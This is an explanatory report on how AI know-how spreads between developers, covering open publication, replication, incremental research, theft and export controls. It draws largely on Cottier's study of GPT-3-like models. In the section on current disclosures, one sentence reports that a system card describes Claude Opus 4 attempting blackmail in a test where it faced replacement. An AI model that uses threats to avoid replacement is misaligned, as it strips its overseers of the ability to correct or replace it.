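# How AI know-how spreads: publication, replication, incremental research, independent discovery and theft

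## What AI know-how is and what it means for it to spread

AI know-how is the trained models, code, data, ideas and practical skill that a developer needs to build and run an AI system. It usually spreads to other developers, who read about an advance in a paper, rebuild it, reach something similar through their own research, or take it without permission. AI policy researchers call this spread *diffusion*, and it can involve companies, universities, governments or individuals with a good computer.

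The main empirical study of how AI know-how spreads is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Ben Cottier wrote it in 2022 during a fellowship at that think tank. It covers GPT-3, a language model that the company OpenAI announced in May 2020, and eight similar models. Those models are old by the standards of late 2026, but Cottier's vocabulary is still useful. To understand it, readers need some idea of what a language model is and what goes into one.

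### Making a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. It contains a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The weights start out random, and an automatic process called training adjusts them repeatedly to make the predictions more accurate.

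Developers build a model in stages, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). They first collect text and other data, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form the model can learn from. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. In post-training, developers refine it on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants during post-training, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.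 Finally, the developer adds software, such as filters and web access, and releases the whole as a product. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

AI development has four inputs: compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent. *Compute* is the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training a model like GPT-3 takes six operations per weight per token of training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

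An *algorithmic insight* is an idea about how to design, train or run a model better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, sorts these insights by when they apply. Some concern training, such as the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Others apply after training, such as using human ratings as a reward. Others make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its answers.

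Insights of this kind save latecomers a lot of compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, an eightfold saving over two years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the research group Epoch AI estimated a faster rate of sixfold each year, or 36-fold over two years. The two estimates use different data and different measures of performance, so the gap is unsurprising. On either estimate, a developer that starts two years late can match an old result with a small fraction of the original compute, provided that the insights have reached it.

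### Holding the weights, using the model, knowing how

A finished model is a file of numbers called weights. At two bytes per number, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Running the model is harder, since a single copy needs at least five of the best AI chips of 2022, which had 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, train it further, remove its safeguards or study its inner workings, and its developer may never know. Most users of the leading models don't have the weights. They use an application programming interface (API), which lets them send text to the developer's machines and get text back. The developer can log their requests, refuse them, charge for them and close accounts. OpenAI even let customers fine-tune GPT-3 (train it further on their own examples) through its API without giving them the weights.

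Cottier estimated that generating 150 million English words in 2022 would cost $240 in compute by running BLOOM, a freely downloadable model about the size of GPT-3, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. But running BLOOM required a very good computer science graduate and three months of effort, while using the API required almost no skill.

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) defines an *open source* model as one released with its training data and code as well as its weights. He classes Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi as open-weight, and the research institute Ai2's OLMo as open source. Open source models are uncommon. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition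 of open source AI requires. People can use and adapt a model released without that recipe, but the release doesn't enable them to make another.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same distinction when discussing theft. Stolen weights give their new owner a working model immediately, without further research, while a stolen insight provides no model but can be applied to every model the new owner trains from then on. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's ratings. If a rival had obtained the core of this technique before its inventors published it, the rival could have improved each of its later language models. It would still have needed the chips, data and engineers to train them, and the best option for an actor without these might be to sell the idea.

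Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, while insights are spread across code, internal documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to pass on in a phone call. Some of what people know is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that they cannot fully write down. An engineer who has overseen several large training runs learns which spikes in the error curve will pass and which mean the run should be stopped, but might struggle to state the rule. Colleagues learn such skills by working alongside the engineer. This is one reason why talent counts as a separate input, and why a complete set of documents may not be enough for a newcomer.

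Developers guard even indirect evidence of what they know. The evaluation organisation METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

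### Diffusion, mechanisms and factors

In writing about AI, *diffusion* can mean the spread of know-how between developers, but it also has two other meanings. Economists and governments mostly use it for the spread of AI products among users, as Bengio and colleagues do when they report that over half the population uses AI in some countries. People can use a model every day without acquiring any of the know-how behind it. Engineers also speak of *diffusion models*, programs that make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

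Cottier defines diffusion as an actor acquiring an existing *artifact*, which can be any product of AI research or development: a trained model, the code for training it, a dataset, an algorithm or an insight. The actor need not acquire the original copy. A *diffusion mechanism* is the final means by which an actor acquires an artifact that another actor had first. A *diffusion factor* makes a mechanism easier or harder but is not itself the final means. Training a replica of someone else's model is a mechanism because it produces the replica, while getting more chips is only a factor, however important. For models like GPT-3, Cottier judged that the need for compute hindered diffusion most, followed by the need for expertise, and that publicity about GPT-3's abilities helped most, followed by sponsors who donated compute and by free software for large training runs.

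Cottier defined a "GPT-3-like" model as one that learned to predict text, uses all of its weights for every prediction, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. Seven of the nine models in the case studies qualify; the other two were clearly weaker but interesting for other reasons. The evidence came from public sources and from interviews or emails with about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. The project took roughly 500 hours, with most of the research done between April and August 2022. Cottier acknowledged that the study covered only a handful of cases in one narrow field, and that the ranges of its numerical estimates often span a factor of ten. Cottier excluded leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered so far. That may well have been right, but a study based on public sources and voluntary interviews would have had trouble detecting them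 if they had mattered.

The mechanisms differ in whether the holder consented, whether the recipient got a copy or recreated the know-how, and whether the recipient would have had it anyway.

| Mechanism | What happens | Consent of the holder | Copy or re-creation | Would the recipient have had it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The makers release the artifact to the public, or allow someone else to | Yes | Copy | A large lab perhaps; a lone researcher hardly |
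| Replication | The recipient trains a new model from scratch to the same design, with nearly the same performance | Not needed | Re-creation | Perhaps something similar, later |
| Incremental research | The recipient makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result | Not needed | Re-creation with changes | Quite possibly, if it was already at work on the method |
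| Leak | Someone with legitimate access lets the artifact out without permission | No | Copy | A large lab perhaps; a hobbyist hardly |
| Theft | Someone takes the artifact without permission | No | Copy | Perhaps later, if the thief can also build |
| Espionage | A state or a rival gathers secrets covertly | No | Copy, or re-creation from secret information | A capable rival probably, later |
| Extortion | The holder hands the artifact over under threat | Only under duress | Copy | A rival developer perhaps; a criminal gang hardly |
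| *Set apart:* multiple discovery | Two actors reach the same idea or result independently | Does not arise | Two separate creations | Yes |

The definitions of open publication, replication, incremental research and multiple discovery follow Cottier's wording. Cottier's full definition of replication, which is too long for the table, requires an identical architecture, a random starting point, and benchmark scores within 2% of the original's, a threshold Cottier conceded was somewhat arbitrary. Leak, theft, espionage and extortion, which Cottier named but did not study, have their everyday meanings, which overlap. For example, a foreign intelligence service that bribes an employee to copy a file commits both theft and espionage.

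Multiple discovery differs from the other routes because nothing passes between the parties, although both may have drawn on the same earlier work. Cottier's summary still lists it with the mechanisms because it affects what secrecy can achieve. Hiding an idea from a lab that was about to find it independently delays that lab very little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count this in an insight's "shelf life" and suggest that some innovations confer an advantage for only weeks, others for years. The time gained by keeping a given secret is the *counterfactual delay*, which is how much later others would have had the artifact without a particular publication or leak. The last column of the table suggests that this delay depends far more on who the recipient is than on the mechanism.

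The table has no row for one important practice, *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The result is a re-creation, but it draws directly on the original, whose owner may or may not have agreed.

### One chain, three recipients

The phrase "final means" is neat on paper. The history of GPT-3 shows what it leaves out.

OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3, sold access through its API and kept the weights. Its customers could use the model but did not acquire it, so in Cottier's sense it did not diffuse to them. Two years later Meta's AI researchers finished OPT-175B, which they had trained from scratch to match GPT-3, so Meta acquired its model through replication. Meta then let researchers apply to download OPT-175B's weights, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people in universities, government and industry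 could get them. A university group that downloaded the weights acquired the model through open publication, or something close to it, since Meta could turn applicants down.

The university got a model equivalent to GPT-3 through "open publication", though OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights. Each label correctly describes how one recipient got its model, but adding up the labels can mislead. Downloaders soon outnumber builders, so open publication looks like the way such models spread, as it did in Cottier's own tally once OPT-175B was out. But the university could download the model only because Meta had rebuilt it, and Meta could hardly have done that without OpenAI's paper. Anyone who wanted to keep the model from the university could have acted at any of these steps, but the label shows only the last one.

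Cottier noticed the problem and called part of it a *diffusion cascade*, in which the spread of related artifacts, such as datasets, smaller models, software tools and descriptions of methods, leads to the spread of the model itself. The term also applies to the artifact, not to the organisation that receives it. DeepMind, one of Google's AI labs, had the engineers and the chips for a model like GPT-3 well before it built one. According to Cottier, it lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful, and it gained that insight through open publication. DeepMind then built its own variant, a case of incremental research.

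### Why it matters who has what

Diffusion affects who leads in AI, by how much, and how many others are close enough to overtake the leader. It can also speed up the leader, who is unlikely to discover every useful idea first and can borrow ideas from the others. The lead is currently a matter of months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

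When the lag is short, many people soon have know-how that only a few companies had before, and some will misuse it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques applied after training, because these are cheap enough for a small team, or one person, to make a public model considerably more capable. But outsiders can properly examine a model for faults only if they have a copy, and wide access helps people whom no large company would serve. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster's speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a model that diagnoses cassava disease offline on a farmer's phone. In 2022, Cottier weighed such considerations and thought it better on balance for the leading developers to publish less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't take a side and call the question highly contested.

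A lag of 93 days could result from close reading of published papers, independent work on the same problems, training on a rival's outputs, or theft, so even a short lag does not show how the know-how spread.

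## Open publication

Publication is the only route that leaves a dated public record. A laboratory can announce only its result or also publicly release its data, code and final weights, and most do something in between.

### What a reader can do after each step

| What the developer makes public | What an outsider can then do | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| An announcement of a result | Conclude that the goal is reachable and may be worth paying for | The method, apart from hints |
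| A demonstration or paid access | Test the claim, find the model's weak points, collect its outputs | The method and the model |
| A paper without training details | Learn the general approach and drop less promising ones | The settings that make it work |
| Training details and hyperparameters | Plan a similar training run without a long search for settings | Working software, data, chips |
| Training code | Start from software that works and adapt it | Data, chips, experience |
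| Training data | Skip the collecting and cleaning, and check what the model learned from | Chips, experience |
| Weights | Run, alter and study the model at once | The recipe for making another |

Developers can release a model's training code and weights separately, in either order. The chip maker Nvidia published the training code for its Megatron language model but kept the weights private. In December 2023, the French company Mistral posted a link to the weights of its Mixtral model without the training code or any explanation.

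*Hyperparameters* are settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers in the network and how far each correction moves the weights. Finding good ones takes trial and error, which uses compute. Developers published these settings for nearly all of the nine models in Cottier's 2022 study. They did not release training code for five of the models, and they released the full dataset for only one, GPT-NeoX-20B.

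EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time contributors, built GPT-NeoX-20B while trying to replicate GPT-3. They lacked the resources to search for good hyperparameters, so they based theirs on GPT-3's. Cottier guessed that this saved them two weeks. Cottier also estimated that published hyperparameters cut the compute cost of a full GPT-3 replica by 8%, or about $440,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 1% to 20%.

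Code would have helped more. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have finished two months sooner and Meta's OPT-175B team two weeks sooner. Meta had less to gain because it had more engineers, and they were more experienced. EleutherAI's volunteers also worked part-time, so the same work took them more weeks. Even good code needs adapting, because each company arranges its chips differently. The lack of a ready dataset delayed EleutherAI by perhaps another four weeks. Without any funding, it built and published its own dataset, The Pile. Meta, a far richer company, then used part of The Pile to train OPT-175B.

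Cottier thought that published weights did little for the leading developers, because the first downloadable models like GPT-3 arrived two years after it, when Google and DeepMind had already built better ones. That reasoning is weaker now that open-weight models trail the leading models by about three months. Other developers also build on published weights quickly. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion weights, which it had made by taking the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama and training them to imitate R1.

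### The existence proof

An announcement can change what other laboratories do even if it doesn't explain the method, because it provides an *existence proof*, the knowledge that something has worked. Suppose a laboratory could spend $5 million on a training run that would be worth $20 million if it worked. The run makes sense only if its chance of success is above 25%, so a laboratory that puts the chance at 15% won't try. If a rival then announces that it has done the same thing with similar resources, the laboratory's estimate rises well above 25%, and the run becomes worth trying.

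The GPT-3 paper was arguably a more consequential release than the model. OpenAI never published the weights, yet rivals built comparable models well before anyone could download an equivalent. Before the paper, they had lacked a good reason to spend so much on a single language model. Geoffrey Irving, the last author listed on DeepMind's paper about its model Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" to scale up. The first comparable model Cottier found, HyperClova from the South Korean company Naver, came out a year after GPT-3, and many more followed. A year was more than enough time to build such a model, so most of them probably began after the paper appeared.

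OpenAI's GPT-3 paper also included hyperparameters and detailed test results, so its influence was not due only to the news that a very large model worked. Four months earlier, OpenAI researchers had published *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow. A bold reader could have inferred much of GPT-3 from those formulas. DeepMind was also developing predecessors of Gopher before GPT-3 appeared.

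A clearer example came in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning, but it did not publish its method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and credited o1 in its paper as the first model to show the benefit of longer reasoning. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so R1 can't be attributed entirely to OpenAI's announcement either.

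The hardest thing for a developer to keep secret is that a new ability is possible, because a company that wants to sell the ability has to tell customers about it.

### Late release

Some developers have delayed releasing a model rather than withholding it permanently. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It published a paper but released only a version less than a tenth of the full size, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce disinformation and spam. It watched for signs of misuse as it released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then two computer science graduates had trained and posted their own replica.

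OpenAI delayed the paper itself for its next model, GPT-3. Cottier estimated that the GPT-3 team could have published four months sooner, and the Gopher team nine months sooner, if they had started preparing their papers as soon as training ended. Both teams seem to have waited partly to understand and reduce the possible harms before the public had access to such a model. Cottier thought both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, an inference from how strongly others reacted to GPT-3 once they knew of it and how much others could learn about training from Gopher's paper.

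Delaying a paper can hold back more information than delaying the release of a model's weights. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 kept the best weights from the public for nine months, but outsiders knew from the first day that the model existed and roughly how it worked. A late paper also holds back the evidence that a result is possible, and outsiders can't copy a result they haven't heard of. The delay gives the developer a head start too, though outsiders can't easily tell whether that is its purpose. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI to stay ahead of competitors.

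The Chinese company Moonshot has tried a different compromise. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced the model on 23 October 2026, and published the weights twelve days later. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the published model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

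### Why developers publish, and why they stop

Researchers care a great deal about credit, and Cottier guessed that this was the main reason even secretive companies kept publishing training details, because people more readily believe a result they can check and good researchers prefer employers who let them earn a reputation. A company that published nothing would have trouble hiring them.

Some companies publish to help sell their other products. Nvidia's Megatron code helps people train models on Nvidia's chips, whereas with the finished weights, some of them would not have needed to train their own. Downloaded models also need chips to run on, and Nvidia has since become a political advocate of open weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes a campaign that Nvidia led in 2026 with the newly formed Little Tech Association,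 after some US officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models. The campaign seems to be part of why the government left open-weight models out of its AI risk review.

Others publish on principle, often in reaction to someone else's secrecy. Meta's researchers said they released OPT-175B because restricted access to large language models was hindering work on bias and toxicity. BigScience, the research collaboration behind BLOOM, gave similar reasons. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3 therefore helped prompt others to publish two similar models.

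Governments also have reasons to favor openness. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) describes a feedback loop in which free Chinese models attract users worldwide, who adapt and improve the models, which attracts more users. Openness also suits laboratories that are short of advanced chips, and Luong does not settle whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it out of necessity. American companies make a similar case in the United States. According to a letter Microsoft (2026) published, US leadership should be judged by whether the country builds "a strong, open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector", not by whether it has the single best model.

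AI laboratories withhold research for several reasons, and it is hard to tell which matters most. Publication helps competitors, may help criminals, and attracts regulators' attention. As Luong notes, knowledge about training, infrastructure and data is a large part of an American laboratory's advantage, which gives the laboratory a strong reason to treat it as a trade secret. Yet Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that "ethical concerns were the single most important reason" why Google had not released its language models, and that the company was wary of using such models even in its internal products. Turc may well have been right about 2022, but in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google opened a public chatbot built on LaMDA, one of the models it had held back. Google still kept the weights, which was both cautious and in its commercial interest.

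### What the leading laboratories disclose now

In 2022 Cottier predicted, with 70% confidence, that the three leading language model developers would publish less on average than they did then in every later year until AI transforms society. This prediction has held up well for flagship models. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the number of weights and layers, the learning rates and the mix of training data. OpenAI gave none of these for GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety.

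By 2025 American companies usually released a new flagship model with a *system card* or *model card*, a document describing what the model can do, how it behaved in tests and what safeguards it has. Outsiders now learn more about how a leading model behaves than they did in 2020, but much less about how to build one. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 is more than a hundred pages long and describes how the model attempted blackmail in a test where it faced replacement, but it omits the number of weights. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 identifies the type of network and the chips used to train it, but also omits the model's size.

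Disclosures in 2026 have followed the same pattern, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show. In December Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is useful for estimating what a competitive model costs, but Kaplan gave only an upper limit, with no figures for individual models.

The American companies do publish some weights. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. Two days later it launched GPT-5 without releasing the weights. Google also publishes the weights of its small Gemma models. Both companies publish more weights than they did in 2022, but their best models and the know-how behind them have stayed closed.

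### China's releases and Meta's retreat

Cottier's second forecast, also at 70%, was that for at least five years some developer would stay within a year of the best models and want to spread what it had. Cottier suggested Meta as the candidate. Such developers exist in late 2026, but the leading ones are Chinese.

DeepSeek has published far more than weights. Its report on V3, the model underneath R1, describes the network's design and gives the chip-hours used in training, worth about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier experiments. The R1 paper describes two approaches that failed, and knowing about failures can save readers as much compute as knowing about successes. In February 2025 DeepSeek also released much of the software that keeps its chips busy, but it did not release its training data. In Luong's assessment, DeepSeek popularised large *mixture-of-experts* networks,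 which use only part of the network for each token, and reasoning through intermediate steps before answering. It invented neither technique, but both are now standard in leading models.

Alibaba, by contrast, is moving toward closed models at the top of its range. Most of its Qwen models are open, but it did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, whose launch Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). A company can withhold a model's weights and still be fairly open about it, as Alibaba was with Qwen3-Max, an earlier closed flagship. Luong could list that model's size as a trillion weights and its training data as 36 trillion tokens. For Grok 4, from the American company xAI, Luong had only an outside estimate of 1.7 to 3 trillion weights.

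After OPT-175B, Meta released the weights of its Llama models with some restrictions. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that open source was the right path for AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Luong cites reports from later in 2025 that Meta might keep its next flagship model, code-named Avocado, proprietary. A company that gives away models because its main business is something else can reverse that policy as soon as it wants to sell them.

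The Chinese releases depend on political approval as well as on business. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that the releases have continued, although observers have predicted a forced end to them ever since R1. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called in a speech for both encouraging "open source and openness" and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

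### What the law counts as published

US export rules restrict sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad, but they exempt published material. *§ 734.7 Published*, from the continuously updated online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. The definition also covers a manuscript sent to editors, co-authors or conference organisers, as long as the author intends it to become public if accepted. A model like OPT-175B, which Meta released only to approved researchers, might not qualify.

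The two exceptions are certain encryption software and files that a machine can use directly to make gun parts. Both work as soon as someone loads them into the right machine. Model weights are similar in that respect, but the regulation has no exception for them.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of some model weights. It required a licence to send a closed model's weights to any country if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Open-weight models were exempt. *The Open Weight Paradox* calls the rule largely symbolic, partly because a developer could publish its weights to the whole world without the licence it needed to send them to one foreign customer. A practical defence of the exemption is that no authority can recall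 a file that thousands of people have copied. The department is not currently enforcing the rule, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

The department went much further with closed models in June 2026. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on servers under the company's control. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both for every customer. The legal affairs site Lawfare explained that the company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points to a difficulty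 with this approach, since the department's own export bureau had earlier taken the view that merely potential access does not count as releasing technology. The department later eased the block.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 23 AI technologies to a list of banned and restricted exports, but China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A new open-source release counts as an export if it contains a listed technology. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the ministry's assurance that such releases would get automatic licences, in effect as soon as the developer files the paperwork. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) lists joint research abroad among the other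 activities that would qualify for these licences.

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they export anything on it. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another developer of open models, had registered, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The same account said the rules would ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data".

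The US and Chinese governments agree about what is already public but differ about nearly everything else. An American developer needs no export licence to publish its model's weights, while a Chinese developer may soon need one, though the government might grant it automatically. For closed models, the US is stricter. US officials treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export, while the Chinese draft would let foreigners use even a restricted model through an API, a website or an app. Xie and Huang report that the ministry's test is whether the restricted technology itself leaves China.

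### Who learned what

Anyone can look up when DeepSeek released R1 and what it disclosed, but finding out who learned from it is much harder, and the obvious statistics don't help much.

Luong counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Each derivative shows that somebody obtained the weights and changed them, but not that they learned how Alibaba made the original. Download counts are even less informative. A company that downloads a model once and copies it to ten thousand machines adds one download, while an automated test that fetches the same model every night adds 365 a year.

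Citations miss the most important readers, because only people who publish can cite, and the laboratories best placed to use a rival's method now publish the least about their own methods. If an engineer at OpenAI read about DeepSeek's failed experiments and cancelled a similar one, no citation would record it. People can also learn from a headline that something is possible, without opening the paper.

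The best evidence is what those who learned from others' work disclose about it. EleutherAI stated where its hyperparameters came from, and Irving told Cottier how GPT-3 had spurred DeepMind on. Cottier collected such remarks in 2022 by questioning roughly 30 people. Anyone repeating this today would have to question people whose employers keep even the pace of their research secret.

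## Replication of published results

A developer that has read about a model but can't download it may train its own. Cottier counts the new model as a replica only if it started from random weights, has an identical architecture and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks (standard tests).

### What counts as a replica

Training starts from random numbers, so someone who replicates GPT-3 ends up with 175 billion numbers that differ from those in OpenAI's file but produce similar text. They also learn how to make such a model, which they would not learn by copying the file. Reproducing a finding takes much less work than replicating a model, because a researcher only has to show that a reported effect is real. In January 2025, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, spent less than $30 training a small model to solve an arithmetic game. The group reproduced DeepSeek's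 finding that, through reinforcement learning alone, a model can learn to check and correct its own attempts, but it did not replicate DeepSeek's far larger model.

Replicators rarely use an identical architecture. GPT-3 alternates between dense layers, in which each token can draw on all the tokens before it, and sparse layers, in which it can draw on only some of them (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). EleutherAI used only dense layers because they are simpler to program (Black, Biderman and colleagues, *GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022). BigScience's researchers did the same when planning BLOOM, reasoning that sparse layers save almost no compute in models with more than 100 billion weights (*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, 2022). OPT-175B uses ReLU, a simpler activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) than GPT-3's (Zhang, Roller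 and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). These changes probably matter little, but a definition of replication that required an identical architecture would exclude OPT-175B, the only successful replication that Cottier found.

Cottier chose the 2% threshold partly because Zhang and colleagues at Meta had described OPT-175B as "comparable" to GPT-3, so the test of Meta's claim rested partly on the claim itself. OPT-175B only just passed, with average accuracy about 2% lower than GPT-3's across 14 benchmarks. The Meta team found that it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three, and left two tasks out of the average because each seemed to favour one of the models. Some of the tests were also very small, and on one with 56 questions, a single answer changes the score by 1.8 percentage points.

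After Cottier published the study, readers objected that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse. Some of them may have been comparing it with later versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Cottier nevertheless conceded that, in hindsight, OPT-175B probably should not have counted as a successful replication. Without it, there was no known successful replication of GPT-3 in the two years Cottier examined, although several companies had built models as good or better.

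### What the replicator has to supply

GPT-3's paper described the training data only in outline. Black and colleagues call the data "almost certainly the biggest known unknown factor" in comparing their model with GPT-3. For OPT-175B, Meta collected about 180 billion tokens from news, books, websites and Reddit discussions. It trained the model on 300 billion tokens, so it must have used much of the text more than once. Meta left out parts of The Pile that had made training unstable in smaller models.

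A replica trained on different data can behave differently from the original even when their average scores are close. OPT-175B was more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text, but considerably better at recognising hate speech. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both differences came from the unmoderated Reddit discussions in its training data. EleutherAI's models were better than GPT-3 at arithmetic, perhaps because The Pile contains so many equations.

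The replicator also has to keep a very large computation running. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each doing up to 147 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the 3.15 × 10²³ operations in GPT-3's training would take about 25 days, but Meta's run took about two months. Hardware failures forced the team to restart it by hand at least 35 times, and Zhang and colleagues estimate more than 70 automatic restarts. The team also replaced over 100 machines. Sometimes the model's error shot up, and the team had to resume from an earlier saved version with smaller corrections. At one point they switched to a different training algorithm, saw progress stall, and switched back.

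Papers can also contain mistakes. EleutherAI set the learning rate of GPT-NeoX-20B, the number that controls the size of each correction, between the rates of two GPT-3 models, 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴. The paper gives the result as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, almost certainly a misprint for 0.97 × 10⁻⁴. A reader who copied the printed number would train with corrections a tenth of the intended size. A mistake in EleutherAI's code also gave the model two separate normalisation steps (rescalings of the numbers passing through a layer) instead of the one shared step in the design. By the time anyone noticed, training had gone too far to restart. Later experiments with small models suggested that the code mistake did no harm.

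### Skill that the paper can't carry

The best-known study of why written accounts aren't enough is *The TEA Set*, in which the British sociologist Collins (1974) examined how laboratories learned to build a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. It cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built one before could make a simple version in a few days.

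Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Several people he spoke to had tried to build it from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Even that often failed at first, because the people with working lasers didn't fully understand them. One of them admitted to having four contradictory theories of how the lasers worked. One laboratory struggled to machine the electrodes to the precise curves its source had specified, while another used aluminium banister rail for them and had no trouble. A group outside the sample built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

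Some of this difficulty came from secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let others do it. Several scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but didn't volunteer anything, so visitors missed what they didn't think to ask about. Collins's evidence therefore can't show how much of the difficulty came from tacit knowledge and how much from people holding back. A later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), describes Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat them, and Collins thinks missing tacit knowledge was part of the reason.

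EleutherAI learned by talking to experienced researchers, much as the laser builders had, even though a program is an exact set of instructions that anyone can copy, which should make AI easier to replicate than lasers. Stella Biderman, one of EleutherAI's leading members, told Cottier that the group spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic before training GPT-NeoX-20B. The group had also trained several smaller models, and Biderman thought it had probably been a bit lucky.

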